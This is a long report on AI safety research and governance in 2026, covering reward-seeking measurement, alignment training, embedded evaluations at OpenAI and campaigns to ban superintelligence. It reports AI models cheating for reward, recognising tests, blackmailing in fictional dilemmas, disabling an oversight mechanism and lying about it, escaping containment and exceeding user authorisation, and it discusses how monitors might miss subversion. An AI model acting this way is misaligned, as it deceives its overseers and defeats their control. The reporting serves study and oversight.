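Because the measurement is indirect, the researchers also tested it on models whose inclinations they already knew. They trained three models to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and the method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat for reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that one had a grader gap of 86 points,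 against 33 for the same model without the cheating. The gap moved far less in the other model, whose tendency to cheat was weaker.

The 87% comes from checkpoints that had no safety training, not from any model that OpenAI released. The documents also shifted the models' behaviour, apparently by making them think more about honesty in general. The upward trend appeared on some tasks and was weaker on others. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of coding task they tested, and can't rule out that some quirk of the documents favoured one party. But the comparison between early and late checkpoints is harder to dismiss, because the researchers treated both the same way.

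This matters for the 2025 result because a reward-seeking model will score very well on a test of honesty if it correctly guesses that its testers reward honesty. Further training against bad behaviour may teach it only to recognise when it is being graded. Reading its reasoning won't always reveal this. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model had written nothing about a grader.

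The study is also a good argument for Apollo's strategy. An outsider testing a finished product couldn't have done it, because it required checkpoints from the middle of a training run and permission to train them further. It found a problem that ordinary tests would probably have missed, though it didn't find a way to fix it.

### How far alignment training carries over

Anthropic has tested fairly directly whether good behaviour generalises. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

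Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%.

A quite different set of examples worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Claude faces no temptation and takes no action in them, but training on them still improved how it acted when it was tempted. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour than models trained on dilemmas like those in the test.

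Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), combined with fictional stories about admirable AIs, also reduced the rate of blackmail in one experiment, from 65% to 19%. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is good evidence for the reader who objected to *The Compendium*, because the documents and stories looked nothing like the test.

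In the same experiments, training a model on dilemmas like those in the test improved its test score without reducing its misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Anthropic had trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas of this kind. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

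Two other projects from Anthropic's fellows programme are also encouraging. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. Developers may therefore be able to influence what a model learns from its alignment training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

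That counts against the claim that there is too little time, because AI agents might compress years of alignment research into months. But the agents were improving scores on existing benchmarks. This approach would fail on a model that hides its faults from the benchmarks, and so far people have had to find such faults before an agent could start fixing them.

The clearest evidence in the other direction also comes from Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training frequently generalises badly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team used to aim mainly to understand fully how neural networks work. It now puts more effort into research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because Claude and other AI systems have already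 misbehaved towards real people and computer systems.

Lindsey also reports that models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The 2025 anti-scheming study depended on reading what the models wrote. OpenAI warned then that the field was unprepared for models that could tell when they were being tested and whose reasoning nobody could read. Evidence since then suggests that models have become better at recognizing tests and that their reasoning has become harder to read.

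Kutasov and Lindsey don't necessarily contradict each other. Some kinds of training generalise well, many don't, and researchers seem to learn which do mostly by trying them. Kutasov and colleagues admit they don't fully understand why their best methods work. They have no systematic evidence on how the methods will fare as models grow, and they don't believe the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They write that aligning superintelligent AI "is still an unsolved problem".

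### One set of results, two readings

From Apollo's side, this looks like a young science making progress. Researchers could provoke scheming in 2024, reduce it by 2025, and in 2026 measure a tendency that earlier tests would have missed. They also published reasons to doubt each result. On this view, the obvious next step is the deeper access that the four claims for embedded evaluations would require.

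A campaigner can take the same history as a warning. Each time researchers improved a score, they found a new reason to think it measured something other than alignment. Meanwhile, ordinary commercial training unintentionally made models better at recognising tests and more attentive to their graders. Conjecture said in 2023 that AI would react to the people studying it. Campaigners would add that this is happening with models nobody regards as superintelligent.

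Even people pleased with today's models may share the worry about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes that he thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. *No, alignment isn’t solved*, from the AI news site Transformer, similarly concludes that parts of the problem are proving easier than people feared, but that the hardest part is untouched because current models aren't really superhuman.

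The campaigners have good reason to say that no known method would control a superintelligence, since Anthropic's own researchers agree that the problem is unsolved. Their claim that no method will arrive in time is much less certain. Researchers have made quick progress on the faults they can measure, and AI is starting to speed up their work. But nobody has shown that this progress extends to faults a model conceals.

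A blind trial would fairly test Apollo's bet. A developer could train a dozen models, give some of them a hidden goal, and let embedded evaluators examine the checkpoints, training data and records of internal use. If the evaluators couldn't identify the models with hidden goals, and did no better with full access than with the finished models alone, the case for deeper access would be very weak. Hobbhahn's 2023 pledge would then seem to require Apollo to say so and to oppose building more dangerous models. Højmark and colleagues took a small step towards such a trial when they trained three models to please a known party, but the researchers knew the answers in advance and the models had no reason to hide.

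It is harder to say what would change the campaigners' minds. The most relevant result would be for researchers to record, before training a much more capable model, how they expect it to behave when it believes nobody is watching, and to be right for several generations in a row. Methods that still work on a model 4.7 times larger are a modest start. The campaigners could still reply that superintelligence is the one case nobody can test in advance, and that repeated success with weaker models doesn't guarantee success there. Only a well-tested theory of why the methods work would fully answer that objection. Even then, Miotti would want a ban, because a company in a hurry could ignore the solution.

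## Whether the companies can be trusted

Developers' past conduct bears on Miotti's worry about a company in a hurry. Apollo has tested unreleased models since 2024, so outsiders can see some of what developers did with its findings. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators much deeper access than they had ever had, and the company has since had time to start keeping that promise.

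### What developers did with Apollo's findings

Apollo's bluntest public warning was about an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. After testing it in 2025, Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, either publicly or inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic published this advice that May in the system card for the finished model. It said that the early version had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions, that its own testers had seen much the same behaviour, and that it had since largely fixed the problem. Anthropic did not seek a comparable outside assessment of the finished model.

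It is hard to tell how much difference Apollo made. Anthropic never publicly released the version Apollo had warned about, which is what a good warning should achieve. But Anthropic had noticed the fault independently and would presumably have fixed it anyway, and Apollo had no chance to check the fix. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such a harsh verdict on its own work.

Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes an earlier case in which the results were made public. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 with OpenAI before the model's public release, then published a paper of detailed results alongside the system card. In one test, which OpenAI reproduced in the card, o1 switched off a mechanism meant to oversee it and denied this in a follow-up interview. Apollo couldn't read o1's written reasoning, so it asked o1 for summaries. OpenAI cautioned that these might not be faithful,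 and they were a poor substitute because o1 had just lied to the people asking for them.

OpenAI released o1 anyway. That was defensible, because Apollo's tests at the time showed only that a model could scheme when pushed. The findings got wide press coverage, but nothing in the published account suggests that they delayed its release.

Apollo's access has improved since then. In July 2026, it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release checkpoints as well as recent OpenAI models, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Its influence on releases is still hard to see. When Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic released the model without one. Apollo has had a clearer effect on research, since its 2025 joint study with OpenAI produced an early method for reducing scheming.

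Apollo did not stop a finished model in any of these cases. The record may be unfair to Apollo, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer quietly retrained a model after a bad result or ignored the result.

### The break-in and the September pledges

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to have changed what developers were willing to offer more than any evaluation did. OpenAI's agents had escaped the environment meant to contain them. Axios reported that OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier-model development. OpenAI also let outside evaluators, including METR, investigate.

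By the start of October, several OpenAI agents had broken out of test environments within a few weeks, and in one case the company took two and a half hours to stop the agent, according to *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026). Because software can do a lot in that time, evaluators have good reason to examine a company's monitoring and emergency procedures along with its models.

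In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to responsibly keep scaling at top speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and both were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

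The pledges followed on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman promised in a post on X that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Apollo Research understood the companies' commitment to cover training, evaluation and deployment.

"Employee-like" is a demanding standard if a company takes it literally. An employee can read the internal chat, ask a colleague why an alarm went off, and come across a training run that nobody thought to mention. An outsider who sees only approved documents can do none of this, and is unlikely to find a problem that the company hasn't noticed or would rather ignore.

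After its pledge, OpenAI revealed six more safety incidents on 16 September, along with a new process for staff to report such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Five days later, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, gave outsiders a standard for judging what came next. GovAI recommended continuous assessments, with a clear route for escalating concerns and detailed reports published by the evaluators at least quarterly. It said the assessments should cover, at a minimum, how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and how well aligned the models are.

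### The firings

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three employees. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety. According to Constantin, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that they had given company details, including some about how OpenAI's systems are built, to an outside group that tests AI models. An OpenAI spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company denied retaliating, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026).

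Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They describe three rather different situations.

- Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter describes internal policies for that work as "being developed in real time", and maintains that he tried to follow them as they then stood. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had objected to the manner of his communication with METR, and that Korbak's answer was that talking to METR was his job.
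- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He maintains that he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

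So by their own account, contact with METR was at issue for only one of them. They also deny leaking to The Information, a technology news site, for its article on new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor.

Balesni helped found Apollo. The letter calls him a founding member, which fits his early role as one of the two leaders of its evaluations. He also worked with developers in another way, by taking a job at OpenAI. The job gave him far more access than any visiting evaluator had, but it also meant OpenAI could dismiss him.

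Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI has not published its investigation and the three have an interest in defending themselves. Both accounts could be partly true, since people can break a company's rules in good faith while the company is still writing them. Balesni and Korbak went further than the letter in their first interview (Roose and Newton, 2026, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*). They said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, an accusation about motive that is much harder to prove.

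The firings matter to Apollo's strategy whichever account is correct. Evaluators learn a great deal from staff who are willing to explain things, and those staff have now seen colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with outsiders. The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with safety organisations. It also raised the concern that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give auditors much narrower access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, so the first of these did not happen.

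### What the November pilots allow

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would host staff from four organisations. The announcement came with protocols for resolving disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results.

Apollo agreed to send six people for four months. Goodfire, the interpretability company that Sharkey and Braun had joined, would study what goes on inside models during training. METR would look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, would examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and the organisations' own announcements show that the four agreements differ a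 good deal.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish what it learns |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one very large training run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, is planned |
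| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, unpaid; may not publish results about models used only internally |

METR's agreement lets it choose its own searches and experiments within the run, so it has some freedom to follow a lead. Goodfire's looks more like contract work, as Mowshowitz points out. Such work may be very useful for making models safer, but it does less to inform the public.

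Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its restrictions most plainly. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for further access, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, because the case for embedding rests largely on the risks of models that the public never sees. Transluce can at least send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It takes disputes first to its contact at OpenAI and can then escalate them to executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. It will also publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

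Apollo's first report will cover training incentives, and its second will cover evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI would detect subversion. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

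The agreement also limits whom Apollo can talk to. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," she added, referring to the staff messaging system. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to unlisted employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

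OpenAI has a reasonable case for some of this. Its training methods are valuable, and a careless remark could be wrong as well as secret, so asking the company to confirm it before publication can protect accuracy. The approved list is harder to defend because the employee an evaluator most needs to hear from may not want the company to know about the conversation. This rule prevents employees from speaking in confidence, just six weeks after the firings.

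Altman's pledge therefore remains unmet. Korbak called it an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's 12 September statement. He was still glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners for worthwhile investigations, which seems fair. By GovAI's standard, two reports in four months is about the right frequency, but neither Apollo's visit nor Transluce's is continuous.

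### One claim, followed through the terms

Apollo Research wants developers to support four claims. The third, that no model attempted subversion while the company was using it internally, illustrates the effect of these terms. The people and events in this example are invented.

Apollo would begin with OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged, both of which OpenAI promised to provide. If the flags include nothing serious, that shows only that the monitors caught nothing serious, so Apollo also needs to read records that they did not flag. If models had made five attempts, scattered at random, and Apollo read a tenth of the records, it would have about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing all five. If it read half, the chance would fall to about 3%. These figures assume that Apollo recognises every attempt it reads, so the real chances of missing all five are probably higher.

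Suppose an approved engineer mentions that one team's agents ran without a monitor for a week. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It can look for a log that proves it, or ask OpenAI for an attestation. If there is no log and OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say in its report that OpenAI declined to confirm something relevant and explain how this weakens the conclusion, but it presumably can't reveal what the engineer said. Readers would know there was a gap without knowing whether it was a week with no monitor or something trivial.

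If the engineer isn't on the approved list, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before the conversation gets that far. A nervous engineer might then say nothing, and the report would leave out a gap that nobody had told Apollo about. This is a worse problem than redaction, because Apollo can at least describe what OpenAI took out.

Finally, suppose Apollo finds a transcript in which a model tries to disable a monitor. The claim would then be false, and OpenAI can't suppress that conclusion just because it is embarrassing. OpenAI can have the transcript redacted if it contains confidential details, and readers would then have to trust Apollo's description.

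The report could therefore refute the claim quite convincingly with one good example, but confirming it would be difficult. At best, Apollo could honestly report that it saw no attempt in the records it examined, and list what it could not examine. OpenAI would be entitled to publicise that finding, and many people would take it to mean that its models had never tried anything.

### The December complaint

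By early December, Apollo's Alex Meinke was complaining on social media that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to part of one model's training. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo had accepted those terms as a compromise and now thought OpenAI was giving it less than they had agreed.

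If Meinke's description is right, Apollo couldn't assess the third claim at all, because internal use isn't part of training. Nor could it assess whether OpenAI would detect subversive reasoning. It could assess whether training had rewarded subversion, but only for the part it saw, and a problem could have entered at another stage. In a memo quoted by Faisal, Nightingale similarly judged the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

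OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called Meinke's post a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while the two sides were still talking.

The word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI's November announcement divided Apollo's work into two stages, and the first of Apollo's planned reports covers training incentives. A first stage limited to training would fit that plan, and OpenAI may sincerely expect to provide the rest later. But for the first stage alone, it had promised access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", which is much more than a single part of a single model's training. In the remarks Faisal quotes, Chen also did not say how much wider the initial access was meant to be, which would have been the simplest way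 to answer Meinke.

So far the evidence supports Apollo's account, though most of it comes from Apollo and from a group that shares its concerns. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the scope it intended. Talks were continuing in early December and the pilot had more than three months left, so OpenAI could still provide everything it announced.

### How much restraint the companies have shown

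OpenAI has also done something that a company indifferent to safety probably wouldn't do. In late September it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own safety tests. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", meaning that it tended to go beyond what its users had permitted (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). This is the best evidence on the companies' side, because OpenAI gave up a launch in the middle of a race.

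The decision is stronger evidence than the partial pause after the break-in at Hugging Face, because doing nothing then would have been very awkward. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and customers would have complained. So the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that behaved perfectly for customers and worried only safety researchers, which is the case where Apollo thinks outsiders are most needed.

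Anthropic went further in early December by delaying its next frontier pretraining run until at least January 2027, as EconoTimes reported. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model for their work.

The delay could turn out to be very short. A company that announces in December that it will wait until at least January has committed to about four weeks, and outsiders can't tell how much it gave up unless they know when the run would otherwise have started. Anthropic can also keep improving its existing models in the meantime. The delay has some value as a precedent, since Leahy argued that a company that slows down alone drops out of the race. A few weeks is too short to test that argument, and he would probably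 say the delay was that short because a longer one would have put Anthropic out of the race.

The 14-day interval may matter more. It applies after a model exists and before anyone outside has looked at it, which is the period that worries Apollo. It also covers AI research, where a misaligned model could interfere with its successor. Two weeks is longer than some of the testing periods Lawrence Chan complained about. The interval's value depends on what Anthropic does with the time and on whether an evaluator is there to see it. An embedded evaluator could easily confirm that both measures had taken place, which was part of the reason Amodei gave for having them.

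All of these measures are voluntary, and the companies can reverse them on their own, though they may still be sincere. Pachocki and Coxon disagree about whether to stay at a frontier developer, but both describe companies under too much pressure to be relied on to slow down by themselves. If they are right, outsiders can infer fairly little from good intentions inside OpenAI or Anthropic about what either will do when a rival is about to overtake it.

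### Whether evaluators lend developers credibility

Conjecture's leaders accused ARC in 2023 of helping OpenAI to "safety-wash" GPT-4. The charge is more serious now because OpenAI cites its work with outside evaluators when it argues against government oversight. According to Faisal, OpenAI argues that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organisations like Apollo. The New York legislator Alex Bores says OpenAI has also tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory audits. An evaluator who accepts an invitation on those terms helps OpenAI's argument by taking part, whatever the evaluation finds.

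OpenAI has been open about wanting the credibility. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists the wish to "foster trust in the depth of our capability evaluations and safeguards" among its aims. This is a legitimate aim, and companies hire financial auditors for the same reason. The trust is a problem only if it goes beyond what the evaluators were able to check.

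Evaluators reply that they can prevent this by publishing the limits. Apollo Research calls its rights to do so "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot. The first few weeks suggest that these rights work better than a cynic would expect. In its own announcement, Transluce denied having employee-like access. Von Arx could point out the missing Slack access and the approved lists within two days, partly because Apollo had published its conditions. NPR put the researchers' doubts in its headline, and Meinke's complaint led to more critical coverage in December. Among people who follow the subject closely, the pilots have probably hurt OpenAI's credibility more than they have helped it.

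Outside evaluation has also produced evidence that developers probably did not welcome. In November METR reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development, and some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation. If the campaigners' charge were right, we would expect the opposite. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in would also have been easier to doubt if OpenAI had carried it out alone.

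But publishing the limits only helps people who read them. A busy lawmaker may hear that four independent organisations are working inside OpenAI but never hear about the approved lists. The right to publish also comes from an agreement with OpenAI, which could offer a worse one next time. Chen's response to Meinke shows that using the right can annoy OpenAI, which Apollo relies on for further access. An evaluator can also be candid about its limits for years without learning whether the models are safe.

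Apollo could answer the charge more fully by stating in advance the minimum access it would need to stay. OpenAI would then know that if it narrowed the scope below that level, Apollo would leave publicly, and OpenAI would lose the endorsement as well as get some bad press. But Apollo would risk losing its only access to OpenAI's training, and a less demanding evaluator might replace it. That risk is the best argument for staying in a disappointing pilot, though it resembles the labs' argument that a careful company should build AGI before a careless one does, which Leahy objects to.

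## Whether political pressure can stop development

A law could restrain developers whether or not they wanted to slow down, and ControlAI has spent two years trying to get one passed. Its small staff has won over a surprising number of politicians and drafted a bill that a British MP has introduced. But no country has banned superintelligence, and most of the politicians who support ControlAI have signed something much milder than a ban.

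### Country by country

ControlAI has got furthest in Britain. It began approaching parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts among them, and about three of its staff do this work. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 supporters, according to a 2026 study on the EA Forum by lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 sit at Westminster, split almost equally between the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords. The other 32 sit in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Politicians who weren't already supporters signed about half the time when ControlAI met them, which is very good for a cold approach.

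Recruitment seems to have slowed, though. California Insider reported that the total passed 100 in December 2025, so the first 100 names took about a year, or roughly eight a month. The next 25 arrived at about five a month. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who has worked most closely with ControlAI on legislation, still put the total at "over 125". Miotti expects recruitment to speed up as support grows. The slowdown may be because ControlAI signed up the most receptive politicians first, or because its staff have moved on to other work.

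The campaign has also prompted some activity in Parliament. lgonza and the co-author credit ControlAI with spearheading two debates in the House of Lords, and a Commons committee has approved another debate on advanced AI. On 18 March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as a likely large-scale failure of critical infrastructure or severe harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on what might cause such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. NC12 would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and the Commons had not yet considered it when the study appeared.

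The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026, goes much further. ControlAI wrote it with support from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would restrict the precursors to superintelligence and create new criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment. It would also oblige the government to seek a global ban. But it is a private member's bill, proposed by an individual MP rather than the government, and very few of these become law. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often use them to draw attention to a subject.

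In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Leahy and Alfour testified to the House of Commons ethics committee in December 2025, Miotti followed in March 2026, and Leahy spoke to a Senate committee in April. ControlAI launched a Canadian lawmakers' campaign in June and now counts more than 30 supporters there. The campaign calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, whereas the British statement calls only for binding regulation. The Canadian names, though fewer, may therefore be better evidence of support for a ban than the 125 British ones.

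ControlAI's American work is newer. By May 2026 it had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices, with the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee. It also supports the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that followed the OpenAI break-in in July. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the bill would let regulators act in stages, by slowing a model down, limiting access to it, suspending it or shutting it off. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve the evidence. The bill is weak evidence of ControlAI's influence, however, because Lieu was worried about AI long before ControlAI reached Congress. When ControlAI began briefing lawmakers in 2024, he was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI.

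| Country | Support | Proposals in the legislature | Ban in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 125+ lawmakers for binding regulation | Emergency shutdown amendment (March 2026); bill to ban superintelligence (September 2026) | None |
| Canada | 30+ lawmakers for ControlAI's campaign | Committee hearings | None |
| United States | 18 members of Congress briefed by May 2026; number of supporters unclear | AI Kill Switch Act, with ControlAI's support; Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, ControlAI's role unclear | None |

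ControlAI has also held briefings in Germany, and it says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers across the four countries.

### How impressive 125 signatures are

lgonza and the co-author concluded that ControlAI's British campaign was among the fastest and most efficient they could find. They are not neutral, as they openly say. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and counts some of its staff among its founders. ControlAI commented on a draft, and the figures for its campaign come from its own reports and staff.

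They compared ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns, chosen for variety in method, size and political setting. They looked at how fast each recruited, how many people worked on it and what advantages it started with. Some of the eight are hard to compare with ControlAI. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from voters, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors, and Results UK counted members of parliamentary groups it had built up over 40 years. The Conservative Environment Network and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group both organised Conservative MPs from within.

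The other three asked parliamentarians to endorse a specific demand. Zero Hour calls for a new climate and nature law, the People's Pledge called for a referendum on EU membership, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask called for Britain's first binding climate law. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's figures.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters per month | Supporters per year of one parliamentary worker's time |
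|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 8 | about 31 |
| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 4 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7 | 17–29 |
| Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10 | 6–12 |

ControlAI did well for the staff it had, though Zero Hour may have done as well with the help of volunteers. The claim about ControlAI's speed is weaker. The People's Pledge and the Big Ask counted only MPs in their totals, and ControlAI recruited only about 46 MPs, or three a month. The People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast. It also had much better luck, because 61% of the public already wanted a referendum and Boris Johnson signed within ten days, while ControlAI was raising a subject that few politicians had heard of.

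The comparison also shows that signatures don't guarantee legislation. Zero Hour, the campaign that lgonza and the co-author consider closest to ControlAI's, has almost twice as many signatures, but they credit it with no legislation. The Big Ask did produce a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008, with signatures from 64% of MPs, letters from about 200,000 people and a coalition of more than 100 organisations. ControlAI has signatures from about 46 MPs, roughly 7% of the Commons.

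The study rates ControlAI's request as a high level of commitment, which seems generous. In its statement, ControlAI asks Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation", so a Labour MP who signs it is asking a Labour government to keep its promise, and might not vote for prison sentences.

Ministers also matter more than backbenchers when a government decides which bills to put forward, and they hear mostly from companies. From the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, official records show at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, while ControlAI had about one. At the department responsible for AI, Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, and everyone from outside the industry had 28 in total. The comparison is somewhat unfair because ControlAI deliberately concentrated on parliament, but its plan eventually has to win over ministers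 too.

### The American ban bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence.

The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Its official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defines the term in two ways. The first is an AI system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

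The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

A separate, temporary pause would cover advanced systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. An administration that disliked the law could shorten the pause by staffing the department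 quickly and writing weak rules, but the ban on superintelligence would remain.

A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means being dissolved.

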